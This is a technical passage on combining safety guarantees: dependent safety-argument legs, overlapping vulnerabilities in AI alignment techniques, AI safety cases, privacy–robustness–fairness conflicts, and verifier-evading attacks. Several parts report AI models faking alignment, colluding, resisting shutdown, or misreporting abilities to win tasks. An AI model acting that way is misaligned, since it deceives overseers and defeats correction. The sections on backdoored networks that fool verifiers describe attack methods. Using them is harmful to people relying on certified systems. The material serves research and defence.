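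A second argument can lower an expert's confidence in a claim, because an expert who has seen a surprising result can't ignore it and go back to the earlier evidence. Protective equipment is different, since a second shutdown system can't make a reactor less likely to shut down as long as it doesn't interfere with the first.

Littlewood and Wright write that their results do not show whether such cases arise when real experts judge real systems, and that some of the beliefs in the example look unrealistic, including the near-certainty about the specification. Their pessimistic assumption about wrong specifications probably strengthens the effect, since a real verifier would reject some systems even against a wrong specification. They also searched for the opposite case, in which helpful tests lower the confidence gained from a helpful proof, and found none.

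*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) provides a more general reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument, five of them based on Bayesian networks. They knew of little evidence that any of the twelve would give trustworthy results in practice, and they found that nine gave an implausible result in at least one case. Littlewood and Wright's analysis is most useful for prompting engineers to ask whether an argument succeeds because the system is good or because the check is bad.

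### Assumptions that exclude each other

Two arguments for the same claim are most useful when their assumptions rarely fail together. At the extreme, one assumption is true exactly when the other is false, so one of the arguments always applies. The camera's contract for clear weather and the radar's contract for fog are an example. But if two contracts guarantee different properties and their assumptions can't both hold, a buyer who wants both properties at once is never guaranteed them, as in the merged friction contract.

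The same relation between assumptions therefore has opposite effects in the two uses. If each assumption is true with probability 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Relation between the assumptions | At least one is true (enough for one claim with two legs) | Both are true (needed for two properties together) |
|---|---|---|
| Always true or false together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Never true together | 1 | 0 |

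The two probabilities in each row add up to 1. In general, they add up to the sum of the assumptions' separate probabilities, however the assumptions are related. If those separate probabilities stay fixed, making the assumptions less likely to fail together helps a two-legged argument by as much as it harms a claim that needs both properties. A team should therefore base its proofs on the same assumptions where it can if it wants two properties, but avoid sharing assumptions if it wants two arguments for one property.

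Exclusive assumptions have a drawback even for a single claim, because at most one leg can apply. Bloomfield and Littlewood give a formula for two statistical legs of this kind. If neither assumption holds with probability r, and a leg whose assumption holds still leaves doubt α, the total doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. Their numerical example gives each assumption a 90% chance of being true, which is impossible for two exclusive assumptions. If instead each is true with probability 0.475, neither is true with probability 0.05, and α is 0.1, the doubt is at most about 57% with one leg and 14.5% with both.

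That is a large improvement, but exclusive legs can never reduce the doubt below 10%. Whichever assumption is true, the claim depends on one body of evidence, and no other leg can reveal a mistake in it. Legs whose assumptions can both hold are better in this respect, as long as the assumptions seldom fail together.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers of advanced AI systems increasingly rely on redundancy, which they call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have appealed to the idea, and gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always coincide.

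Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds of answer they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
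- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find and change the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants, and developers train the next model on the combined results.

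They asked whether each of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may start pretending to be aligned early in its development. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task may cause bad behaviour in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Finally, a model may generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way.

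In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition:

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
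| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, but they share five vulnerabilities, so using all three adds little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two, and conclude that a technique with more weaknesses can be more useful than one with fewer if its weaknesses differ from those of the techniques already in use.

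Cost differs from the other six conditions because it can determine whether a layer exists at all. According to the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no vulnerability. But if no company is willing to pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering is the only defence against early deception and dangerous generalisation.

Dung and Mai filled in the table's 49 cells with their own judgements, reasoning from published work, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Some cells conflict with their text, where they describe capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI and write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail under different conditions from training techniques.

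A shared "yes" can also exaggerate the overlap between two techniques' vulnerabilities. Human feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation both have a "yes" for capability growth, but for different reasons. Human feedback is vulnerable because people can't judge answers far beyond their own ability, and weak-to-strong generalisation is vulnerable because one generation of models may be too weak to supervise the next. Slow progress to a very high level of capability would therefore break human feedback but might leave weak-to-strong generalisation intact. The table also gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether a shared vulnerability is a major risk or a remote one.

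Layers can also depend on each other directly. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four barriers to an AI catastrophe: technical limits on AI, a ban on research, alignment, and human oversight. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, all four fail with probability 6.25%. But people may well oversee powerful AI systems with the help of other AI systems, which only works if those are aligned. Grossi supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of holding once alignment has failed, and the probability that all four barriers fail rises to 9.375%.

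The original model's formula allows for this dependence, because it uses the probability that each barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed. But people can easily overlook the dependence when they estimate those probabilities. Someone asked how likely oversight is to work will tend to imagine that the other safeguards are working too. Grossi's starting figure of 50% represents ignorance rather than evidence, so the example shows the direction of the error but not its real size.

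### Independence in safety cases for AI

In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues analysed, the part they calculated had no redundancy. The claim is that a company will notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The company must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more day. The illustrative confidences in the evidence for these steps are between 60% and 90%, with some further doubt about how well the evidence supports them. Multiplying gives an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts leaves a confidence of zero.

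Arithmetic supports the suggestion that several arguments for the same claim might do better than one. Two independent arguments can together give 95% confidence if each gives about 78%, because the chance that both fail is 0.22², or roughly 0.05. If each argument has seven components, each component then needs about 96.5% confidence, compared with 99.3% for a single argument. However, if both arguments depend on an assumption that has more than a 5% chance of being false, adding more arguments that depend on it cannot bring the total to 95%.

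Arguments made within one company are likely to share assumptions. Barrett and colleagues note that detection, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same budget, team and research. Reviewers using their checklist check whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible, for example those about the AI model and those about the infrastructure it runs on. A reviewer of a two-legged argument also has to check whether the two legs' assumptions are too similar.

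*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, combines two guarantees for a market in which AI agents bid for tasks. An agent may misreport its abilities to win a task, or it may run a less demanding computation than the one it promised. A well-designed auction limits the probability of misreporting to ε, and a cryptographic check has a negligible probability of missing a substituted computation. In simplified form, the bound on the expected loss is proportional to the sum of these two probabilities. With Guo's estimate for GPT-4, an older model, that sum is about 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from misreporting.

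Guo derives the independence of the two failures from the random oracle model, an idealisation in which a cryptographic hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. (This "oracle" is unrelated to the one that judges test results.) Under this model, the auction and the check use unrelated random challenges. But the sum of the two failure probabilities is a union bound, which holds whether or not the failures are independent, so it doesn't need the idealisation. Independence would matter for a claim that fails only if both protections fail, because the two probabilities could then be multiplied. In the market, either failure alone causes a loss.

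Random challenges also can't ensure that the agents behave independently. One model that plays several roles could misreport and cheat on the same tasks. Guo argues that the bound still holds in this case, which is true of the sum of the two probabilities. Guo is more cautious about combining guarantees for fine-tuned models with guarantees for systems that look up documents, and reports that no satisfactory combined theorem is available, partly because both kinds of error may have a common cause in the training data. Adding the two error probabilities is still valid here too.

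### Why dependent layers are still worth having

In the car with the shared clock, the second layer reduces the probability of failure from 0.145 to 0.0595. This reduction is much smaller than it would be if the layers failed independently, but it still prevents more than half of the failures. A second layer helps unless the two layers always fail together or one interferes with the other. Dung and Mai add that no single alignment technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so the practical alternative to dependent layers is a single layer that is known to be fallible. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, it would help to have another training method ready that makes resistance less likely.

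Engineers can also choose legs so that their assumptions are unlikely to fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be easier for arguments than for software, because people may understand an argument's weaknesses better than a program's. But they think avoiding the other leg's assumptions probably means assuming less, and an argument that assumes less needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

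When the arguments can't avoid sharing an assumption, evidence for that assumption is often the most useful thing to add. In the car, a third detector would lower the probability of failure from 0.0595 to 0.0510. Keeping the two existing detectors but using a better clock, wrong with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, would lower it to 0.0199.

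## Robustness, privacy and fairness guarantees in one trained model

The robustness, privacy and fairness of the car's perception network all depend on the same weights, so engineers can't adjust them as independently as they can the car's clock and brakes.

### Three guarantees and their assumptions

**Certified robustness** means that a classifier g provably gives the same label to every image close to a given image x:

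g(x′) = g(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ < r

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and r is the certified radius. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image many times, has the network label each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. As Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, explain, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the radius

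r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this covers a change of 0.01 in each of 4,096 pixels.

The guarantee assumes a perturbation budget, meaning that nobody changes the image by r or more in L2 norm. A sticker on a pedestrian's coat that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each produces a change of size 10, far larger than r. The guarantee also shows only that the label stays the same within that budget, not that it is correct.

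**Differential privacy** is a property of a training algorithm M. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including someone's photograph in the training data makes any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times.

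The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, achieves this by limiting what each record contributes. At every training step, it computes each record's gradient, the change to the weights based on that record alone. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise in proportion to C. *Beyond Membership* (2025) notes that the resulting bound holds for a given adjacency relation, the rule for which datasets count as neighbours. If neighbouring datasets differ by one photograph, the stated ε doesn't apply to a cyclist who appears in 40 photographs.

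**Group fairness** compares how a classifier h treats two groups. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, uses the example of loans. Let h = 1 mean that the bank approves a loan, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay it, and A the applicant's group. Equal opportunity requires that

Pr[h = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1] = Pr[h = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0]

so people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Equalised odds also requires this for people who would not repay, and demographic parity compares the approval rates of whole groups, whether or not their members would repay.

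All three versions assume that the developers know who belongs to which group and that the population stays the same. Suppose the perception network detects 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, regardless of group. If both groups do 20% of their walking at night, the network detects 94.4% of each. In a city where one group does half its walking at night, the rate for that group falls to 89%, so the same weights no longer satisfy equal opportunity.

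### Privacy and fairness that exclude accuracy

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that differential privacy can rule out exact fairness, even for an algorithm with full knowledge of the population. Agarwal found a gap in the proof, which treated a classifier as unfair even though it approved everyone in both groups who would repay. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem. If a learning algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and always outputs a classifier that is at least approximately fair, it can output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

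The proof moves through neighbouring datasets:

1. Suppose the algorithm outputs classifier h with some positive probability on one dataset. It must also do so on every neighbouring dataset, since otherwise the privacy formula would require a positive number to be at most e^ε times zero.
2. Replacing one record at a time turns any dataset into any other of the same size. The algorithm therefore outputs h with positive probability on all of them.
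3. Since the algorithm never outputs an unfair classifier, h must be fair for every population.
4. If h isn't constant, it refuses some applicant from one group and approves some applicant from the other. Imagine a population where everyone in the first group resembles the refused applicant and nearly all would repay, while everyone in the second resembles the approved one and hardly anyone would. Of the people who would repay, h approves nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. So h is unfair for this population, which contradicts step 3.

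A constant classifier trivially meets both requirements. The guarantees become inconsistent, in the sense used for contracts, only when someone also requires useful accuracy.

Cummings and colleagues also showed that a private algorithm can learn an approximately fair classifier with high probability. This is compatible with Agarwal's theorem, which concerns algorithms that never produce an unfair classifier. The chain of neighbours shows only that the probability of an unfair classifier can't be zero. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the probability of producing a given classifier may shrink by a factor of up to e^1000, or about 10^434, from one dataset to another. A private algorithm could therefore produce unfair classifiers so rarely that nobody would ever see one.

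The theorem also requires δ to be zero. If δ is positive, an outcome with a probability of at most δ may become impossible on a neighbouring dataset, so step 1 fails. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that existing algorithms that combine a positive δ with equalised odds therefore don't contradict the theorem. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) objects that developers rarely use pure differential privacy.

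*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, exact fairness rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy guarantee. Suppose a bank knows only which of two equally large groups each applicant belongs to, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other would repay. Approving only the first group would be right 90% of the time. Equal opportunity here requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, and any such policy is right only 50% of the time, no better than approving everyone.

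*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves a limit on how much fairness a model loses through private training, which is the more relevant question for ordinary datasets. As the number of training records grows, the private model's fairness approaches that of its non-private counterpart. The limit is tighter if the non-private model is confident in its answers for each group. This result is more encouraging than the impossibility theorem, but the non-private model may itself be unfair.

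### Interference during training

Logically compatible guarantees can still interfere with each other because of the training methods used to achieve them. DP-SGD, for instance, often makes a network less accurate for small groups. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that records from under-represented groups tend to have larger gradients, so the limit C on gradient length reduces their influence more. If C is 1, a typical record with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps all its influence, while an unusual one with a gradient of length 4 loses three quarters of its influence.

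A later defence can also remove what an earlier one relies on. To recognise stolen copies of a model, its owner can put a small white patch on some training images and give them a wrong label. A copy of the model will then give that label to any image with the patch. This watermark is a backdoor, which an attacker could also use to control the model. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, makes the network more robust but also suppresses backdoors. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, cite experiments in which adversarial training made such watermarks ineffective.

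In experiments, a watermarked network recognised its owner's patch on 99.9% of test images. Fine-tuning the network on clean images to remove backdoors reduced that figure to 10.2%, about the same as for a network that never had a watermark. The fine-tuning does not distinguish an owner's patch from an attacker's.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey such side effects in *SoK* and conjecture that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes. They measure memorisation of a record as the probability that the model labels it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. A watermark requires the model to memorise odd examples, but differential privacy limits how much it can memorise any single record.

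Private training and watermarks are still logically compatible, because an owner can mark thousands of images and the privacy bound for thousands of records together is extremely loose. In earlier experiments, DP-SGD suppressed white-patch watermarks, but watermarks made of subtle changes survived, probably because the marked images looked more like ordinary ones. Watermarks can also survive adversarial training if they use larger changes than the training covers.

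### How adversarial training breaks the privacy accounting

Adversarial training can also invalidate the privacy proof. In DP-SGD, removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to hide a change of that size. A program called a privacy accountant then calculates ε from the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

Now suppose developers add three altered copies of each photograph, and the program treats the original and the copies as four separate records. It limits each record's gradient to C, so one person's photograph can change the sum by up to 4C. The noise is still scaled to C, which makes it a quarter as large as it should be. The accountant still outputs the same ε, but the proof behind it no longer applies.

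Wu and colleagues restore it in a method called DP-CERT by changing the order of the operations. The program first averages the gradients of a photograph and its K altered copies, then limits the length of this average to C:

contribution of record i = clip_C( (g_i0 + g_i1 + … + g_iK) / (K + 1) )

The photograph and its copies affect the weights in that step only through this one vector, so the sum again changes by at most C if the photograph is removed. The copies therefore cause no additional privacy loss, but they take more time and memory because the program has to compute K + 1 gradients for every record.

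The averaging must stay within a single record. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, explains that DP-SGD limits each record's gradient before averaging across records. Some common techniques, such as batch normalisation, mix records earlier. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using the average over all images in the batch. Removing one image from a batch of 100 can change the gradients of the other 99 by up to 2C each, so the sum could change by nearly 200C. The 2025 survey lists this as a way to break the privacy guarantee.

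*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2020) instead uses an algorithm that adds enough noise to the training images to make the noisy versions private, then builds the adversarial examples from these alone. The adversarial examples are then private too, by the **post-processing** property, under which any calculation on a private result stays private if it doesn't return to the original data. The total ε is the ε for the noisy images plus the ε for the training objective.

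Private training also slows learning, because it limits gradients and adds noise, and a half-trained network tends to be easier to fool with small changes to an image. Wu and colleagues designed DP-CERT to counter this by training on noisy copies of the images, optionally with a penalty when the network's answers for the original and the copies differ. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, DP-CERT reached up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method for the same privacy guarantee. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of a given radius.

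### Noise that serves two guarantees

Differential privacy and certified robustness have a similar mathematical form, since both limit how much a small change to an input can change the probabilities of the outputs. For privacy, the input is a training set and the change is one record, while for robustness, the input is an image and the change is a slight change to its pixels. PixelDP, a method Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this similarity to certify robustness with the mathematics of privacy.

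Suppose a system adds enough noise to each image that any alteration within the budget changes the probability of every label by at most a factor of e^ε, with δ = 0 for simplicity. After an alteration, the most likely label still has a probability of at least e^(−ε) · p_A, and any other label has at most e^ε · p_B. The label therefore can't change if

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B

With ε = 0.5, the factor e^(2ε) is about 2.7. A label with probability 0.8 is then safe, because no other label can exceed 0.2, and 2.7 times 0.2 is 0.54, which is less than 0.8.

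The 2020 paper on adversarial learning adds noise to both the images and the values inside the network. This noise protects the training data, and the paper uses the rules for adding up privacy losses to derive a stronger robustness certificate from the two sources combined. Noise helps only where it is added, so DP-SGD, which adds it to the gradients during training, doesn't limit the effect of altering an image later. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that standard private training doesn't give strong robustness certificates.

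Private training helps against poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful records in the training data, because it limits the influence of each record. One property can also imply another. Duddu and colleagues cite work in which hiding a person's sensitive attribute from an observer of the model's outputs also made the model fair between the groups that the attribute defines.

### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

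With eleven defences there are 55 pairs, and testing each requires training several networks. Developers would therefore like to predict which pairs conflict. A simple rule allows two defences together only if they act at different stages, before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues refined this rule into a procedure called Def\Con. For a defence D₁ followed by D₂, it asks up to three questions:

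1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, they conflict if D₂ changes the whole model or all the training data, because this overrides what D₁ did. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, does D₁ make use of a risk, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If D₁ does use a risk, does D₂ protect against it, intentionally or as a side effect? If so, they conflict, and otherwise they are compatible.

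The researchers compared both rules with eight experimental results from earlier work and 30 from their own tests of new combinations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs that a rule identifies and the share of conflicting pairs that it identifies.

| Combinations | Correct: Def\Con | Correct: stage rule | Balanced accuracy: Def\Con | Balanced accuracy: stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
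| 8 from earlier work | 7 | 4 | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new ones | 27 | 16 | 81% | 36% |

Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts that Def\Con had missed and raised its figure for the new combinations to 86%.

The stage rule is a weak baseline. It missed every conflict in these tests, because all of them were between defences at different stages, where the rule predicts none. Calling every pair compatible would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used earlier work to refine the procedure, so the result for the new combinations is better evidence.

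One of the two conflicts that Def\Con still missed shows a weakness in its questions, which check whether a later defence overrides an earlier one only when both act at the same stage. The researchers trained a network adversarially and then pruned it, removing some of its weights to get rid of backdoors. Pruning comes after training, so the questions didn't cover this conflict. On a set of face photographs, the network's accuracy on attacked images was 37% with adversarial training alone and zero after pruning.

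The researchers also excluded all ten pairs of training-stage defences from their tests. These include the combinations that matter most for the three guarantees, because adversarial training, DP-SGD and the fairness method all act during training. Def\Con would predict a conflict for every excluded pair. DP-CERT shows that developers can still combine privacy and robustness by modifying the training algorithm, which Def\Con is designed to avoid.

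### Effective defences and valid proofs

Duddu and colleagues called a combination effective if each defence did about as well as it did alone on both of their image datasets. A clearly worse score for any defence on either dataset counted as a conflict. They scored robustness by accuracy under a set of known attacks, and watermarks by recognition rate. These scores measure how well a defence works in tests, not whether any proof still applies, since a network can resist every known attack without having a certificate.

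The privacy score was the ε that the accountant calculates from the training settings, so it would stay the same even if a combination broke the accounting, as in the example with three altered copies. To find such an error, someone has to check the algorithm against the assumptions of the privacy proof.

Each guarantee also reacts differently when a later defence changes the weights:

| Guarantee | After a later change to the weights |
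|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Engineers have to compute the radius again for each image. |
| Differential privacy | The guarantee stays valid if the change used no private records. Otherwise the privacy cost of the change adds to the total. |
| Group fairness | Engineers have to measure the rates again for each group. |

A sensible order is to make every step that uses private records part of the private training, and to measure fairness and robustness last. Developers have to measure fairness on the classifier that people will encounter. Randomised smoothing can change the labels even though it leaves the weights alone, so fairness rates from the unsmoothed network don't carry over to the smoothed one. Publishing rates measured on private records also uses up some of the privacy budget, which developers can avoid by measuring them on public data.

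### Defences in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly measure defences that have no formal guarantee. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 models, each with a defence against harmful answers, social bias or leaks of private data. They made 166 comparisons to see how a defence affected a risk it wasn't meant to reduce. That risk increased by a statistically significant amount in half of the comparisons and decreased by a statistically significant amount in 27%.

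Fairness defences increased a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defences increased a fairness risk in only 5 of 15. The measured effect on privacy also depended on the test. One safety defence made a small Llama model comply with 31% fewer direct requests for private information, but an attack that tried to extract email addresses succeeded 13% more often.

Only one of the 32 models had a formal guarantee. Its developers had trained it with DP-SGD at ε = 8, and it complied with harmful instructions about 17% more often than the same model without private training. The privacy proof remains valid because it doesn't cover that behaviour.

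In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two defences in sequence to models with at most 8 billion parameters. They tested 144 ordered combinations drawn from six defences and six models. In 57 of them, the later defence reduced the risk it targeted but undid some of the earlier defence's progress. Some of these losses were tiny, but 31 were at least a tenth of the earlier progress. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might change some of them.

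The most consistent conflict was between robustness and fairness. On all six models, adversarial training against harmful requests undid 19% to 72% of the fairness gain from either of two earlier fairness defences. The effects of other combinations depended on the model. After a safety defence, training the model to forget certain texts undid 70% of the safety gain on the smaller of two Gemma models, but made the larger one even safer. The order of the defences also mattered. On the smallest Llama model, one privacy defence undid 31% of the gain from an earlier safety defence, but applying the same two in reverse order harmed neither.

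If we treat all six defences as training-stage methods that change the whole model, Def\Con's first question predicts a conflict in all 144 combinations, but only 40% had one. Developers who fine-tune a model several times therefore have to retest the earlier protections after each step.

They may also be able to prevent some of the damage. In the 2026 study, researchers identified directions in the model's internal activity that supported the earlier protection, and added a penalty when later training pushed against them. In six combinations of defences chosen because they conflicted, the penalty reduced the loss of the earlier protection, and the later defence still lowered the risk it was meant to address.

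## Guarantees proved about different models of the same system

Two guarantees can pass every contract check and still be incompatible because the people who proved them modelled the system differently. In the braking car, the perception team might measure the distance d from the camera behind the windscreen, while the controller team measures it from the front bumper, 2 m further forward. The perception component guarantees an error of at most 2 m and the controller tolerates 3 m, so a check that compares the two numbers passes. But an estimate that is 2 m too high for the camera is 4 m too high for the bumper, and the car may brake too late.

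The rules for combining contracts can't reveal this mistake, because they are defined over a single set of conceivable behaviours and assume that d means the same thing in both contracts. But each proof is about a different model. To apply both proofs to a real car, engineers also need to know that every behaviour of the car matches some behaviour in each model.

Two different models can both fit the same system. For example, if one model allows full braking at 3 to 8 m/s² and the other allows 6 to 12 m/s², a car whose full braking is 7 m/s² fits both. A guarantee no longer applies to the real system when its model leaves out something the system does.

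### Exact arithmetic in the proof, rounded arithmetic in the car

Verifiers for neural networks usually treat a network as a function of real numbers. The computer in the car uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. Double precision keeps 53 of them, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers, and the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

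(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both sums are 1. Precision also affects the result. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A network adds up many products for each image. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images the computer processes at once. Some computers do the additions in parallel, so the order can change between runs.

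Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this mismatch to make a network mislabel altered photographs despite a robustness certificate from a verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened each photograph until the verifier only just certified the network's label as robust. Then they found a permitted alteration that left the correct label barely ahead of the next one, and added tiny random changes until rounding errors put another label ahead. They tested 32 photographs from each of two standard collections on five ways of running the network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast algorithm with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

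Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 per pixel but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. An attacker who designs the network can also multiply its scores by ten million, which magnifies the rounding errors by the same factor.

Later work gave such an attacker much more control. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. One neuron computes a sum of the form (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong labels. The network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All ten verifier set-ups tested on switches of this type missed them.

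Other switches react to the order of the additions. One network with such a switch, running on a graphics processor, correctly classified 0.11% of images when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. Every verifier detected that switch, but six of the ten set-ups missed a subtler one that also worked on real hardware. All ten missed a third, although it never activated in the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

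Someone has to plant these backdoors. In a network without a backdoor, rounding mainly matters for images where two labels are nearly tied, as in the earlier attack. This distinction matters to a car maker that buys its network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. Splitting the network into parts, as CoVeNN does, doesn't help, because the method is only as reliable as the verifier it runs on each part.

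Szász and colleagues prove that a standard method of bounding a network's outputs is reliable if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the computer that will run the network. They offer no verifier for unknown or changing orders, and expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the computer. Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations the results cover. They also suggest restricting a network's values to coarse steps. If every correct value is a multiple of 0.01 and rounding errors stay below 0.005, the computer can recover the exact value by rounding each result to the nearest multiple. But researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

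Once engineers write the arithmetic down as an assumption, the hidden mismatch becomes a conflict between stated assumptions. Suppose the proof about the perception network assumes double precision and a fixed order of additions, while the contract that guarantees an estimate within 0.1 s rests on measurements in single precision on a graphics processor. Comparing the two lists of assumptions shows that no single configuration satisfies both.

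### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had already proved both of its main parts secure.

The first part is a four-message handshake in which a phone and a router agree on a fresh key. The proof showed that the key stays secret and that neither device is talking to an impostor. The second part encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, calculated from the key and a packet counter. The proof of this part assumed that no counter value is used twice with the same key.

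Between the two parts, the phone installs the key, which also resets the counter. It does this when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. An attacker can exploit that step as follows:

1. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
2. The router concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The phone's next packets reuse streams that it has already used.

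If two packets p₁ and p₂ are encrypted with the same stream s, the attacker sees p₁ ⊕ s and p₂ ⊕ s, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ to these cancels s and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂. If the attacker can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard request, they can compute p₂ without ever learning the key.

Both theorems remained true. The key stayed secret, as the handshake proof guaranteed, and the encryption proof no longer applied once a counter value had repeated. A contract for the whole protocol would have listed the condition on the counter as an assumption that no component guaranteed. But the handshake model had no packet counter and the encryption model did not include key installation, so neither group could have expressed or checked the missing condition in its own model.

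The repair was a small change that stops a phone from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modeled the handshake, key installation and the counters together, and proved that WPA2 with such repairs resists these attacks.

### Bugs around verified programs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, coordinate data across several computers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

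Eleven of the 16 errors were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols. In one case, a restarting server lost data because the unverified code didn't handle an operating system error the way the proof assumed.

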